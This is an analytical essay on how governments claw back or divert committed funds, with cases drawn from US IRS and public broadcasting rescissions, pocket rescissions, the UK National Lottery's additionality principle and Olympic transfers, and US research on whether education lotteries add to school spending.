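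The third cut came largely from repeating the previous year's budget terms, which Congress does through a stopgap law when it can't agree on a new budget. The Daily Caller News Foundation explains that the 2024 terms included the $20.2 billion rescission, so extending them cancelled the same sum again. Shaw points out in *Appropriations Minibus Includes $11.6B IRS Clawback* that the fourth cut was in the middle of a thousand-page spending package.

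Congress nearly repeated the fourth cut too. It needed another stopgap law in September 2026, and the first House version would have let the rescission carry over. The Senate added language that blocks a repeat until 11 December, according to The Tax Adviser's *Congress approves funding bill that maintains IRS budget*. A repeat would have cut over $11.6 billion, more than the IRS had left.

These rescissions may cost the government more than they save. The CBO estimated that the 2026 cut of $11.7 billion would reduce tax revenue by $38.6 billion by 2035, because the IRS would pursue fewer people who owe tax, which would add about $27 billion to the deficit. But the scoring rules Congress uses let sponsors count the spending cut and ignore the lost revenue. This makes money for tax collectors unusually attractive to cut, even for lawmakers who worry about the deficit.

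Some of the grant also supplanted annual funding, which it was supposed to supplement. IRS officials told TIGTA that the annual budget didn't cover normal operating expenses, so they had used about $5.1 billion of the grant to fill the gap, mostly for wages. That $5.1 billion was nearly a third of everything spent from the grant. In the 2026 law, Congress also cut the annual budget from $12.3 billion to $11.2 billion.

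Some of that $5.1 billion kept the agency running when its annual funding lapsed in October 2025 and February 2026. This is an advantage of multi-year money, but the grant also gave Congress some room to underfund the agency.

Slow spending made the grant easier to cut. By March 2025, more than two and a half years after the act, the IRS had spent $13.8 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Has $23.8 Billion in Funding as Leaders Promise Tech Updates* (2025). Hiring auditors and replacing old computer systems takes years, so a slow start was reasonable. If the IRS had rushed, it would probably have kept more of the money but got less value from it.

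### Public broadcasting and the 45-day procedure

In 1967 Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private nonprofit company that passed federal money to more than 1,500 local radio and television stations. Because its grants helped pay for news, politicians had a reason to threaten its budget. In the 1970s Congress began approving the money two years ahead, so that lawmakers angry about a programme could not immediately punish the stations that broadcast it.

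In March 2024 Congress approved $535 million for fiscal 2026, and in March 2025 it approved the same amount for fiscal 2027. The same two laws cut the IRS grant by $20.2 billion. President Trump signed the second law and, less than three months later, asked Congress to cancel the money for both years.

He used the rescission procedure in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which Congress passed after President Nixon repeatedly refused to spend money on programmes he disliked. Under this procedure, the president sends Congress a list of proposed cuts and can freeze that money for 45 days of continuous session. He must then release it unless Congress has passed a bill approving all or part of the list, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026).

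The act also lets the Senate pass a rescission bill by a simple majority, because the bill can't be filibustered. A minority can use the filibuster to block most other legislation unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate.

On 3 June 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $9.4 billion in funding, most of it foreign aid. The House approved the request by 214 votes to 212. The Senate removed a $400 million cut to a global HIV programme and passed the rest by 51 to 48 on 17 July. The House accepted the change the next day, just before the 45-day period ran out. The resulting Rescissions Act of 2025 cancelled about $9 billion. The White House's figure of $9.4 billion is the amount Trump requested.

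Public broadcasting lost $1.07 billion. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting announced on 1 August 2025 that it would close, most of its staff left by the end of September, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026. PBS, the national television network, cut its budget by about a fifth. Rural stations were in the most trouble because many had relied on federal money for a large share of their income.

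The two-year advance protected the money well when Congress delayed or failed to pass a budget, but not when a majority was willing to pass a new law cancelling it. The special procedure exempted that law from the filibuster, which made it easier to pass than the budgets that had granted the money. Because Congress had approved two years of funding, opponents could cancel both years at once.

### The pocket rescission

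A month after winning that vote, the administration found a way to cancel money without a vote in Congress. Most appropriations expire on a set date, often the end of the fiscal year. The president proposes a rescission fewer than 45 days before that date and freezes the money until it expires, even if Congress never votes. GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* explained on 6 August 2025 why the law does not allow this.

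About three weeks later, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid that was due to expire on 30 September. No president had tried this for nearly 50 years. The administration cites President Carter's 1977 cut, but Carter had first proposed it well before the deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1 billion* (2026).

Aid organisations were already suing over frozen money. Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to commit $4 billion by the end of the month. According to SCOTUSblog, he reasoned that officials had a lot of discretion over how to spend the money but none over whether to spend it. The government agreed to commit another $6.5 billion.

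On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended Ali's order. It said the government had made a "sufficient showing" that the Impoundment Control Act bars private organisations from suing to enforce spending laws, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid* (2025). The court also gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs. It called its reasoning a "preliminary view", according to CBS News.

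In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that the money was about to expire, so a temporary order would keep it from its recipients "for all time" (NTD's *Supreme Court Allows Trump Admin to Freeze $4 Billion in Foreign Aid*). The timing that lets a pocket rescission get around Congress also limits the courts, because a recipient with a good case can lose the money before a judge decides it.

In 2026 Trump did it again, this time with domestic programmes. On 25 September, five days before the fiscal year ended, the White House announced that it was cancelling $810 million. The House had already left Washington until after the November elections. About $567 million of that was for services to refugees, people granted asylum and other non-citizens, according to NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026). Another $70 million was for international education.

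The GAO again found the cancellation unlawful in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), a decision dated 29 September. Its general counsel wrote that withholding money past its expiry date "subverts" Congress's power over spending, regardless of the amount. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, also called the cancellation illegal.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a pocket rescission is legal. Its 2025 order concerned who may sue. The government's foreign affairs argument is plainly weaker for refugee services and housing advice inside the United States, so a new case could go differently, but that won't help private recipients if they can't sue at all. The head of the GAO can sue under the Impoundment Control Act for the release of money, though Cato notes that the act does not address a request made so late in the fiscal year.

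Congress could close the gap by law. Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, has proposed requiring the White House to release money at least 90 days before it expires (Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* quotes a Politico report saying that Republican leaders rejected a ban on requests in the last quarter of the year. They also refused to extend the deadline for spending the foreign aid money Trump had cancelled.

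A distant expiry date gives some protection. The IRS grant lasts until September 2031, so a president could not use this method on it until that summer.

Officials can also withhold money without proposing a rescission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual appropriation, but its director has to request it. In November 2025 government lawyers concluded that the Federal Reserve had no "combined earnings" to give because its interest costs exceeded its income, and the acting director stopped requesting money. National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026) reports that three district courts have rejected that reading. The most recent also ruled that the director has a duty to request what the bureau reasonably needs.

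### How much protection a commitment gives

In all of these cases, the government took money that agencies had not yet committed.

| Money | What the government cancelled or withheld | What was out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention Fund | Appropriations for fiscal years that had not started | Grants already paid |
| IRS grant | The uncommitted balance | $16.5 billion spent by March 2026 |
| Public broadcasting | Payments due for 2026 and 2027 | The payment for 2025, which the corporation already had |
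| Foreign aid, 2025 | About $4 billion that officials left uncommitted until it expired | Money already paid |

Money that an agency has committed is better protected from Congress than from the agency itself. Federal contracts usually let the government end them early and pay only for the work already done. By March 2026, the IRS had cancelled 167 contracts connected with its grant. It had already paid $784 million on them and still owed $8 million, and the cancellations freed $127 million. Most of the contracts were for information technology, so some of the $784 million probably went toward systems that nobody will finish.

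The sums in public health are much larger. By May 2026 the health department had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unpaid, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department had promised this money to particular recipients, mostly in writing, and many of them had presumably relied on it to hire people. The 2026 spending law requires the department to give Congress's appropriations committees three days' notice before ending a grant, but not to get their consent.

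So only money that has left the Treasury was reliably out of reach.

### Should unspent money answer to a new Congress?

There is a good case for letting Congress take back unspent money. A ten-year grant spans five Congresses. The IRS grant passed without a single Republican vote, and three months later voters gave Republicans the House. Elections would matter less if a narrow majority could lock in a decade of spending just before losing power. A supporter of the third IRS cut told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it was money "we should never spend", and he was entitled to vote on that basis.

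A large unspent balance can also mean that the programme needs less money than it received, or needs it later. The IRS had used only about a sixth of its original grant by March 2025. A legislature looking for money for medical research or children's health should take such a balance into account.

Critics of the Prevention Fund argued instead that Congress had too little control over it. Joe Pitts, who chaired the House health subcommittee, called it "a slush fund" that the health secretary could spend without Congress's approval. The use of $454 million for insurance enrolment in 2013 was a fair example. But as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities noted, the complaint was out of date when he made it, because Congress had been directing the money in detail since 2014.

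The case for taking money back depends on elected lawmakers weighing the old use against a new one, so it does not support the pocket rescission, in which they never vote. Cato thinks the $810 million was wasteful and that Congress should never have approved it, but still objects to the president cancelling it alone.

The case is also weaker when the money was part of a bargain. A budget usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so each party accepts some spending it dislikes to get spending it wants. If 51 senators can then cancel the minority's share, the minority has less reason to agree to the next budget. CREW's *Three things you need to know about Trump’s “pocket rescission” proposal* reports that members of both parties made this objection in 2025, and that the government shut down when the fiscal year ended.

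The public broadcasting cut is the hardest for Congress to defend. Congress had approved the money early to protect stations from politicians who disliked their coverage, and Trump accused NPR and PBS of bias when he asked for it back. The stations' supporters could not expect permanent funding, and people who think the state shouldn't pay for news had every right to oppose the next appropriation. Congress could have ended the subsidy and still kept that protection by letting the two approved years run out and refusing to add a third.

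## The UK National Lottery and the promise of additional spending

Britain's classic case of diversion is the Road Fund. In 1909 the government introduced taxes on petrol and cars and promised to spend the money on roads, which made the taxes easier for motorists to accept. From 1920 the vehicle duties went into a separate Road Fund. Car ownership grew quickly, and the fund built up a large reserve. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, took £7 million of it in 1926 and another £12 million in 1927. He also began keeping part of the duty on private cars for general spending.

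Churchill pointed out that the government taxed pubs and racehorses and spent the money as it liked. He called the idea that motorists could claim the whole yield of a tax for ever "an outrage upon the sovereignty of Parliament and upon common sense". He was right about the law, because no Parliament can bind the next. In 1937 the duties began going to the Exchequer like any other tax, and Parliament abolished the fund in 1955.

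The National Lottery held its first draw in November 1994. Ministers said that its money would be additional, paying for things that taxes would not. This was a stronger promise than the Road Fund's, which a government could have kept by spending motor taxes on roads it was going to build anyway. The lottery has raised more than £53 billion, and people have argued about the ministers' promise for most of its history.

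### How the money reaches the good causes

A private company runs the lottery under licence, first Camelot and now Allwyn. According to UK Fundraising's *Government launches call for evidence on how National Lottery good cause funding* (2026), 56p of each £1 that players spend is expected to go to prizes, 23p to good causes and 12p to the Treasury as Lottery Duty. Retailers and the operator share the rest.

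The operator pays the good causes' money into the National Lottery Distribution Fund, an account that the culture secretary controls. The *National Lottery etc. Act 1993* divides each payment between the causes by fixed percentages and names the bodies that distribute it. Arts Council England, for example, gets 69.78 percent of the arts money, and the British Film Institute gets 13.52 percent. The culture department releases money when a distributor asks for it, and the distributor chooses who gets a grant. The 12 distributors are public bodies that operate at arm's length from government, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

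Governments have changed the percentages several times. The 1999 column below comes from *Apportionment of money in Distribution Fund* (1999), the text of the act as it stood that July.

| Good cause | 1993 (%) | 1999 (%) | 2006 (%) | Since 2012 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 20 | 16⅔ | 16⅔ | 20 |
| Sport | 20 | 16⅔ | 16⅔ | 20 |
| Heritage | 20 | 16⅔ | 16⅔ | 20 |
| Charities | 20 | 16⅔ | 50, shared with the row below | 40, shared with the row below |
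| Health, education and environment | 0 | 13⅓ | (see above) | (see above) |
| Projects for the year 2000 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Ministers do not choose the grants, but they have a good deal of power over this system. They can change the percentages by order, without a new act. They also issue directions on policy and finance to most distributors, while the devolved governments direct much of the spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The *National Lottery Act 2006* gave ministers particular control over the largest distributor, the Big Lottery Fund (now the National Lottery Community Fund). The fund must obey directions on what to consider when it picks recipients, and a minister can set minimum and maximum sums for different kinds of spending.

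An official can use these powers to steer money without naming a recipient. In March 2005 the director of the trade department's energy strategy unit emailed a colleague to ask whether they could "slant the policy directions" so that the lottery could pay for a £50 million extension of the gas network. The email leaked, and *Not everyone's a winner* (Klaushofer, 2005), an article in Public Finance magazine, quotes it as an example of what charities feared.

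### Is additional spending a legal duty?

The 1993 act's rules on how to divide the money and what it may pay for do not mention additionality. A sports council must spend its share on sport, but those rules would not stop it from paying for a running track that the government had been about to build.

Parliament put a version of the principle into law in 2006. Section 12 of that year's act requires each distributor to set out in its annual report its "policy and practice" on using lottery money for projects, or parts of projects, that central or devolved government would be unlikely to fund.

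Section 12 imposes only a duty to report, so a distributor that admitted to paying for things the government used to fund would still have complied. The section places no duty on government departments, which are the bodies most likely to use lottery money in place of their own. Its list of funders also leaves out local councils, so a lottery grant for park repairs that a council would otherwise have paid for does not clearly breach the principle as Parliament worded it.

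Convention gives the additionality principle some further protection. In a Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Lottery Reform* (2010), the minister John Penrose said that the chief executive of a distributor such as the Heritage Lottery Fund signs a statement every year that the fund has satisfied the principle, and takes personal responsibility for it. A minister could also write additionality into a direction, which the Big Lottery Fund would have to follow, but ministers can withdraw such directions.

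So additionality is a convention with a reporting duty. A charity that believes the convention has been broken can cite it to ministers, but it has very little basis for a legal challenge.

### Health and education, 1998

The first big dispute began when Tony Blair's government created the New Opportunities Fund in 1998 to spend lottery money on health, education and the environment. To fund it, the government cut the shares for arts, sport, heritage and charities from 20 percent to 16⅔ percent each. This diverted money by widening the permitted purpose.

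The state already spent heavily on health and education, so it was harder to tell whether lottery money was replacing government spending there than with a grant to a theatre or a village hall, where the government might well have paid nothing. The government also gave the New Opportunities Fund policy directions that reflected its own priorities. In *The National Lottery*, a paper for the think tank Theos, Bickley (2009) notes that many people thought the fund broke the additionality principle.

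The fund paid £111,000 for a specialist heart-failure nurse at a hospital trust in Northern Ireland, and more than £4 million to put internet access in every public library there. Neil Irwin of the Northern Ireland Council for Voluntary Action told Klaushofer that these grants used lottery money to shore up public services. Charities also objected to grants for hospital MRI scanners.

The best defence of the fund is that some of its projects led the government to spend more. In 2001 the fund launched a £42 million regional pilot that gave fruit to schoolchildren. The Department of Health later ran a national scheme that gave every child aged four to six a free piece of fruit every day. If the pilot persuaded the department to do this, the lottery money raised total spending by more than its own amount. Out-of-hours schooling also went from local pilots to national policy. The same case would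 be difficult to make for a nurse or a scanner, which hospitals already knew they needed.

In March 2004 the cross-party Commons culture committee concluded that the government was allowing the principle to erode, which the trade magazine ArtsProfessional reported as its strongest criticism. The committee also wanted the Treasury to give up Lottery Duty, which it called a "double hit". At 12 percent, the duty on the £8 billion that players spent in 2025 comes to about £960 million, more than half of what the good causes received from ticket sales. However, Bickley explains that the duty makes up for tax the Treasury loses when people buy lottery tickets instead of other taxable goods.

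The government did not accept that anything had gone wrong. Later in 2004, the culture secretary, Tessa Jowell, was already planning a much larger use of the money when she said that "Lottery money is not government money". Her department said additionality would always be a "guiding force" for the lottery.

### Paying for the Olympics

In June 2003 Jowell told the Commons that the lottery would contribute up to £1.5 billion if London won the 2012 Olympics (Hansard, 2003). Half would come from new Olympic-themed lottery games and £340 million from the sports distributors' existing budgets. If the remaining £410 million was needed, the government would take it from the good causes by changing their percentage shares of lottery money after 2009.

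The committee called this "a straightforward raid", but Parliament went ahead. Part 3 of the *Horserace Betting and Olympic Lottery Act 2004* created a separate Olympic fund and let the culture secretary move money into it from the good causes' fund by order. It also let ministers return Olympic money to the good causes, but did not require them to.

London won the Games in 2005. In March 2007 Jowell announced that they would cost almost four times the original bid's estimate, and that the lottery would provide another £675 million. The Greater London Authority's *The Impact of the 2012 Games on Lottery Funding in London* (2008), a report by a committee of London Assembly members, describes the change.

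| Source of lottery money | First plan (£ million) | After March 2007 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic lottery games | 750 | 750 |
| Sports distributors' spending on Olympic projects | 340 | 340 |
| Transfers from the other good causes | 410 | 1,085 |
| Total | 1,500 | 2,175 |

Camelot estimated that £575 million of the £750 million from Olympic lottery games would come from players who bought an Olympic ticket instead of an ordinary one. On that estimate, the games raised £175 million in new money, or 23 percent of their total, and the good causes lost the rest.

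The Greater London Authority put the amount diverted at £1,835 million, which is all the Olympic lottery money except the sports distributors' £340 million. This figure is too high because it counts all Olympic ticket money as a loss. Adding the £1,085 million of transfers to the £575 million of lost ticket sales gives £1,660 million. The true figure could be higher or lower, since nobody knew in 2008 how many players would switch from other lottery games to Olympic ones.

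The Big Lottery Fund bore most of the second transfer. £425 million of the £675 million would otherwise have gone through the fund to charities and community groups, according to *Will we ever get a Big Lottery Refund?*, an article by the Directory of Social Change, a charity that trains and advises other charities. That is 63 percent, although the fund's statutory share of lottery income was only 50 percent. The distributors for arts, sport and heritage gave up the remaining amount, about £250 million.

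It was hard to say who had lost out, because the distributors promised not to withdraw money from existing projects and the cuts fell on grants they had not yet made. The London Assembly members worried most about small local groups, which had few other sources of income. London had received 24 percent of all lottery money since 1994, largely because of national projects such as the Millennium Dome and Wembley Stadium, but only 10 percent of the grants worth £10,000 or less. A youth club in an outer borough would get little from the Olympic Park, even though both were in London.

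Jowell's spokesperson argued that the lottery exists to fund good causes and that "there is no better cause than the Games". The lottery had paid for large one-off events before, including £2.7 billion of projects for the year 2000. But the 1993 act had reserved a share for the millennium from the start, whereas the Olympic transfers took money that Parliament had already assigned to others.

The Games were also a strange use of money that was supposed to be additional. By 2007 Britain had committed itself to hosting them and had to pay for the site. If the lottery had not provided the £675 million, the government would presumably have found most of it elsewhere.

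The transfer was still lawful, and MPs voted for it. Charities had lobbied hard against it and got a promise of repayment. According to ArtsProfessional, Jowell's successor, James Purnell, also gave them a firm commitment that there would be no more transfers.

### The promise to repay

The government agreed to reimburse the lottery by selling land and other assets on the Olympic Park after the Games. The charities have this promise in writing, but by the summer of 2026, 14 years after the Games, the Directory of Social Change said the assets had yielded "hardly any revenues". Successive governments have maintained the commitment but said that repayments would not begin in earnest until 2030.

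The good causes may never get all of the £675 million back. In its latest accounts, the National Lottery Community Fund expects payments from 2030 but warns that they will be "substantially lower than the £675 million contribution" because of uncertainty about land sales and the housing market. Inflation will also reduce their value. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, £675 million paid in 2030 would buy about 55 percent of what it bought in 2010.

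The charities would be better off if the government had promised a fixed sum on a fixed date. Instead, it promised a share of the proceeds from land sales, so how much they receive and when depends on the property market and on when the government decides to sell, and the government loses nothing by waiting.

### Back to 20 percent

In October 2010 a new government announced that the shares for arts, sport and heritage would return to 20 percent each from 2012, which it expected to bring each an extra £50 million a year (*National Lottery to be reformed* (2010)). The Big Lottery Fund's share would fall from 50 to 40 percent. Ministers timed the change for the end of the Olympic transfers, so that the fund would still receive more cash from its smaller share of a larger total.

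The three shares had fallen to 16⅔ percent by July 1999 because of the New Opportunities Fund, six years before London won the 2012 Olympics. Penrose was wrong to tell MPs that the Games had caused the fall. The 2012 change reversed most of what the Blair government had done, although health and education stayed on the list of permitted purposes.

In the same debate, the Labour MP Paul Farrelly asked whether the extra lottery money for the arts would simply replace grants withdrawn by the culture department, which was planning cuts of up to 40 percent. Penrose replied that there was a "firewall" between lottery money and government grants. Another MP asked whether arts bodies that lost a government grant could apply to the lottery instead. Penrose said that anyone could apply, but he expected a distributor to look very carefully at a one-for-one replacement.

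That safeguard protects individual grants but not whole budgets. If the department cuts arts spending by £60 million in the year that the lottery's arts money rises by £50 million, total spending on the arts falls by £10 million, even if the distributors refuse to replace any lost grant and their chief executives truthfully sign their statements.

### What counts as additional?

People in the lottery system have never agreed on a definition of additional spending. Vanessa Potter, the Big Lottery Fund's policy director, told Klaushofer that ten people in a room could produce 20 definitions.

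The School Food Trust is a good test of whether lottery spending was additional. In 2005 the Big Lottery Fund awarded up to £45 million to the trust, a new body that would advise on improving school meals. The television chef Jamie Oliver had just made school food a national political issue, and the fund's chair had written to Jowell about how the fund and the government could work together on it. Stephen Bubb, who led an association of charity chief executives, said everyone knew that the government had needed to fill a funding gap. The fund replied that it had been working on school food for four or five years and that the trust would not intervene directly in schools.

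| Source | When lottery money is additional | The School Food Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose, for the government (2010) | It does not subsidise or replace core government spending | Fails if the government would otherwise have paid |
| 2006 act | The government was unlikely to fund the project, or that part of it | Doubtful, because school food had become a government priority |
| Big Lottery Fund (2005) | The funding is distinct from the government's and adds value | Passes |
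| Many charities | The work falls outside the state's responsibilities | Fails, if advice on school meals is part of running schools |
| Campbell Robb, National Council for Voluntary Organisations | The work has not yet become mainstream | Passes as an experiment, fails as settled policy |

The Big Lottery Fund's definition is the weakest, since almost any competent grant would meet it. Distributors also spoke of "complementarity", meaning that their priorities happened to match the government's. Such a match makes it more likely that the money replaced public spending, but does not prove it.

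The charities' definition is stricter and easier to apply, but it depends on an agreed list of what the state is responsible for, and that list keeps growing. The definition would also have ruled out the fruit pilot. Charities had a financial interest in the definition, because grants to hospitals leave less money for them. According to Bubb, the lottery supplied about half of the voluntary sector's funding in some regions.

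The 2006 act comes closest to testing whether lottery money adds to government spending or replaces it. But only the government knows what it would have spent without the lottery, and it has a reason to say it would have spent nothing.

The Heritage Lottery Fund took a more practical approach. Its director, Carole Souter, admitted that it sometimes restored parks and buildings that were strictly a council's responsibility. In return, the council had to agree to a ten-year maintenance plan. This committed the council to future spending that the fund could check, although the restoration itself was still not additional.

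Whether lottery money replaces taxes also matters because it affects who pays. Bickley found that the average player came from a household with a below-average income. An earlier study he cites found that, among households that played, the poorest tenth spent 1.88 percent of their budget on the lottery in 1999–2000, compared with 0.63 percent for the richest tenth. When lottery money pays for a nurse whom taxpayers would have funded, some of the cost moves from people who pay a lot of tax to people who buy a lot of tickets. Playing is voluntary, but players bought their tickets after ministers had told them that the money would go to something extra.

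### The fall in income

The good causes have also lost money without ministers taking it. The National Audit Office found that their income rose from £1.36 billion in 2004–05 to £1.93 billion in 2015–16, then fell by 15 percent in a single year, to £1.63 billion. Ticket sales fell by only 9 percent that year.

Much of the difference came from a shift toward scratchcards and instant-win games, which grew from 24 percent of sales in 2009–10 to 42 percent in 2016–17. In February 2017 a draw ticket bought online returned about 34p in the pound to good causes, compared with 10p for a typical scratchcard and 5p for some.

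Over those seven years, total sales rose by 27 percent, but the good causes' income from them rose by 2 percent. Camelot's profit rose by 122 percent, to £71 million. Under the licence terms the regulator had set in 2009, the amount Camelot could keep depended on sales, not on the money it raised for good causes. The regulator thought it would be hard to change the formula before the licence ended in 2023.

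The good causes' share of ticket sales fell from 26.9 percent in 2009–10 to 21.6 percent in 2016–17. At the earlier rate, they would have received about £365 million more in 2016–17, which is over half of the second Olympic transfer. That figure overstates the loss, because scratchcards need bigger prizes to attract players and would have sold less with smaller ones. Still, the 1993 act's percentages only divide the money that reaches the distribution fund. How much reaches it depends on the licence, which gets far less public attention than a minister taking money from the fund.

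The distributors had little cash in reserve when sales fell. In 2004 the distribution fund held £2.7 billion, enough to cover 96 percent of the grants promised but not yet paid. The following year the Commons public accounts committee told the department to set a target for reducing that balance. By March 2017 it was £1.5 billion, against promised grants of £3 billion. The Big Lottery Fund's promised grants came to 342 percent of its balance. Running down an idle balance gets money to good causes sooner and leaves less for a finance minister to take, but a distributor may then have to make fewer new grants when ticket sales drop.

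Income has partly recovered. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the lottery, reports that the lottery raised over £1.8 billion for good causes in the four quarters to December 2025, less than in 2015–16 even before adjusting for inflation. Allwyn hopes to raise £60 million a week by 2034, or about £3.1 billion a year.

### The 2026 review

On 1 July 2026 the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a 12-week call for evidence on how to share out the good causes' money. DCMS's *Public to have their say on National Lottery Good Causes* describes it as the first major review since Jowell's in 2002–03. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said that lottery funding was "literally the public's money" and that people far from the communities were deciding how to spend it. The lottery minister, Baroness Twycross, called the distribution model too centralised. The government wants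 to give communities more say and make it easier for small groups to apply.

The government also restated its commitment to additionality and to keeping distributors at arm's length. Ministers gave the same assurance in 2005 and 2010, and repeating it adds no means of enforcing it. A review that reopens the percentages could matter more, since governments have changed them before without breaching any rule on additionality.

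The Wildlife Trusts' *Nature could miss out from Lottery funding* (2026) objects that the call for evidence leaves nature out of its description of heritage, one of the Lottery's good causes. The National Lottery Heritage Fund has paid for work on threatened species, wetlands and flood risk, and the trusts fear that it might have to stop doing so. Redefining heritage would change who could apply to the fund without taking any money from it.

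The trusts also ask whether an area's funding should depend on how many lottery tickets people buy there. Bickley had criticised the distributors for failing to favour the places where poorer players live. Linking grants to sales would send more money to those places, but it would also reward areas for gambling more.

The call for evidence closed on 23 September, and the government plans to use the answers in later proposals. None of its questions was specifically about the Olympic money. The Directory of Social Change drafted a statement asking the government to repay the distributors in full, and encouraged charities to paste it into their answer to the final question, which invited any other comments.

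## American lotteries for education: measuring how much is added

People in Britain have argued for thirty years about whether lottery money adds to public spending, but they can't observe what ministers would have spent without it. American researchers can get closer to an answer because states started their lotteries in different years and use the proceeds differently. *Education's gambling problem* (Jones, 2013) counted 43 states with lotteries, of which twenty sent all the revenue to education and a handful put it in the general fund.

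### How the comparison works

Economists use a method called difference-in-differences to estimate how much a lottery adds to school spending. Suppose a state starts a lottery for schools and its school spending then rises by 8 percent, while spending in similar states without a school lottery rises by 5 percent over the same years. The difference, 3 percentage points, is the estimated effect of the lottery. If the lottery brings in a sum equal to 5 percent of school spending, then three-fifths of the money was additional. The other states provide an estimate of S0, the spending that would have happened anyway.

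Researchers usually apply the method to many states and years at once. Their models allow for permanent differences between states and for events that affect the whole country in a given year, such as a recession. They also adjust for changes within each state, for example in its population, average income and revenue from other sources.

The comparison can still mislead if states adopt lotteries at unusual times. If a state starts one because its school budget is under strain, school spending would have fallen without the lottery, and the estimate would be too low. If voters have become keener on education, a state might start a lottery and raise school spending for that same reason, and the estimate would be too high.

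Jones tested for this by looking at states two years before they introduced an education lottery. Their revenue and education spending did not differ noticeably from those of other states. Earlier research he cites found that having a neighbouring state with a lottery predicted adoption better than a budget crisis did. This makes the first kind of bias less likely, though two years is a short time to detect a change in voters' priorities.

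### Fifty to seventy cents on the dollar

*The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) provides the best-known estimate. It used data on all 50 states from 1976 to 2000 and found that each lottery dollar earmarked for schools raised school spending by 50 to 70 cents. At the midpoint, an additionality rate of 60 percent, a lottery that brings in $100 million for schools adds $60 million to school spending. The other $40 million frees money for other programmes or lower taxes.

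Evans and Zhang also estimated that a lottery dollar paid into the general fund raised school spending by about 30 cents. Education commonly takes between a fifth and two-fifths of a state's budget, so 30 cents is roughly what schools would get from a dollar of any new revenue. The earmark therefore added only 20 to 40 cents. The 60 percent figure is relevant to a voter deciding whether to approve a school lottery, and the 20 to 40 cents to a legislator deciding whether to earmark an existing one.

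Novarro (2002), in *Does Earmarking Matter?*, got a similar result. She estimated that an earmarked dollar raised education spending by 36 cents more than a dollar with no earmark. Standard economic reasoning predicts a smaller difference, because states spend far more on education than their lotteries bring in. A legislature could therefore cut other education funding by the full earmarked amount and still obey the law.

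Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker (2007), in *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*, suggest how labeling lottery money for education might still affect school spending. Lawmakers may spend more because they fear voters will hold them to the promise, or less because they find that announcing a school lottery satisfies voters.

### Why other studies found nothing

Pantuosco and his colleagues thought their evidence pointed to the second possibility. Using data from 12 states for 1984 to 2001, they compared states that earmarked lottery money for schools with neighbours that put it in the general fund. Faster growth in lottery revenue had a clear positive effect on the growth of school spending in the general-fund states, but no statistically significant effect in the states that earmarked the money.

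The numbers behind this result are less damning for earmarking than the result appears. When lottery revenue grew by an extra 10 percent, school spending grew by an extra 0.7 percent in the earmarking states and 1.4 percent in the others, a difference within the margin of error. An increase of 0.7 percent is also about what schools would see if they received every extra dollar. Lotteries typically supply less than 2 percent of a state's own revenue, which is equal to at most about 7 percent of a school budget that takes 30 percent of spending, so a 10 percent rise in lottery revenue would add about 0.7 percent to that budget.

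Jones's study has the same problem. It covers all 50 states from 1989 to 2008, a period in which 12 of them introduced an education lottery or converted an existing one. His central estimate is that education spending fell by about 1 percent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 7 percent to a rise of 5 percent. On his figures, an average lottery brings in about 5 percent of what an average state spends on education. If 60 percent of that were additional, education spending would rise by 3 percent, which is within his margin of error.

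He also found that spending on everything except education rose by 5.6 percent. The money could have gone there, but something else must also have contributed, because the increase is about twice an average lottery's total revenue. One of the two areas with a significant rise was pensions, unemployment benefits and similar payments, which a state cannot easily expand just because it has money to spare.

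The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When Jones looked only at schools and used the same years as Evans and Zhang, he too found that lotteries increased school spending, but still no significant rise in education spending as a whole. He thinks states may have become more willing since 2000 to offset the lottery money. It is also possible that they offset it in their university budgets all along.

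Much of the earlier research followed a single state before and after it started a lottery, or compared all the states in a single year. Most of it found little or no gain for education, and some found a loss. These studies deserve less weight because neither design can separate the lottery's effect from the effects of other differences between the years or the states.

Jones found that private donations to education charities fell by about 8 percent after a state introduced an education lottery, even though the charities had not cut back on fundraising. Donors apparently concluded from the lottery's advertisements that education needed their money less. An additionality rate calculated from government budgets does not include this loss.

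### Colleges gain, poorer students lose

By 2009, half the states earmarked lottery money for higher education. *Supplement or Supplant?* (Bell, Wehde and Stucky, 2020) compared all 50 states from 1990 to 2009 and found much better results than most research has found for schools. State funding for colleges rose by about 5 percent, starting in the second year after a state adopted the earmark. Scholarships based on grades rose by 135 percent.

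Grants based on financial need, however, fell by about 12 percent, a cut that would not be visible in figures for total student aid alone. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue for higher education*, a summary of the same research, suggests that lawmakers may have been responding to affluent voters, who prefer scholarships for good grades.

The increase in college funding calls for caution because it remained even after lottery money and other non-tax revenue were subtracted. The earmark may have encouraged lawmakers to spend more tax money on colleges, as Novarro's result would suggest. But the states that adopted these earmarks may already have been giving colleges higher priority.

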